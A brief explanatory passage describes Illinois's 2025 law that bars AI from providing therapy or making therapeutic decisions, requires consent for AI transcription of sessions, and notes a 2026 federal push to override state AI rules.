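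In August 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which restricts the use of AI in therapy. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let an AI communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. They may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they need the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes sessions. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

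The law may change. *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the White House urged Congress in March 2026 to override many state rules on AI. For now, a chatbot can't treat clients in Illinois even if it has excellent trial results, while a companion that doesn't claim to offer therapy may not need to be tested in trials.
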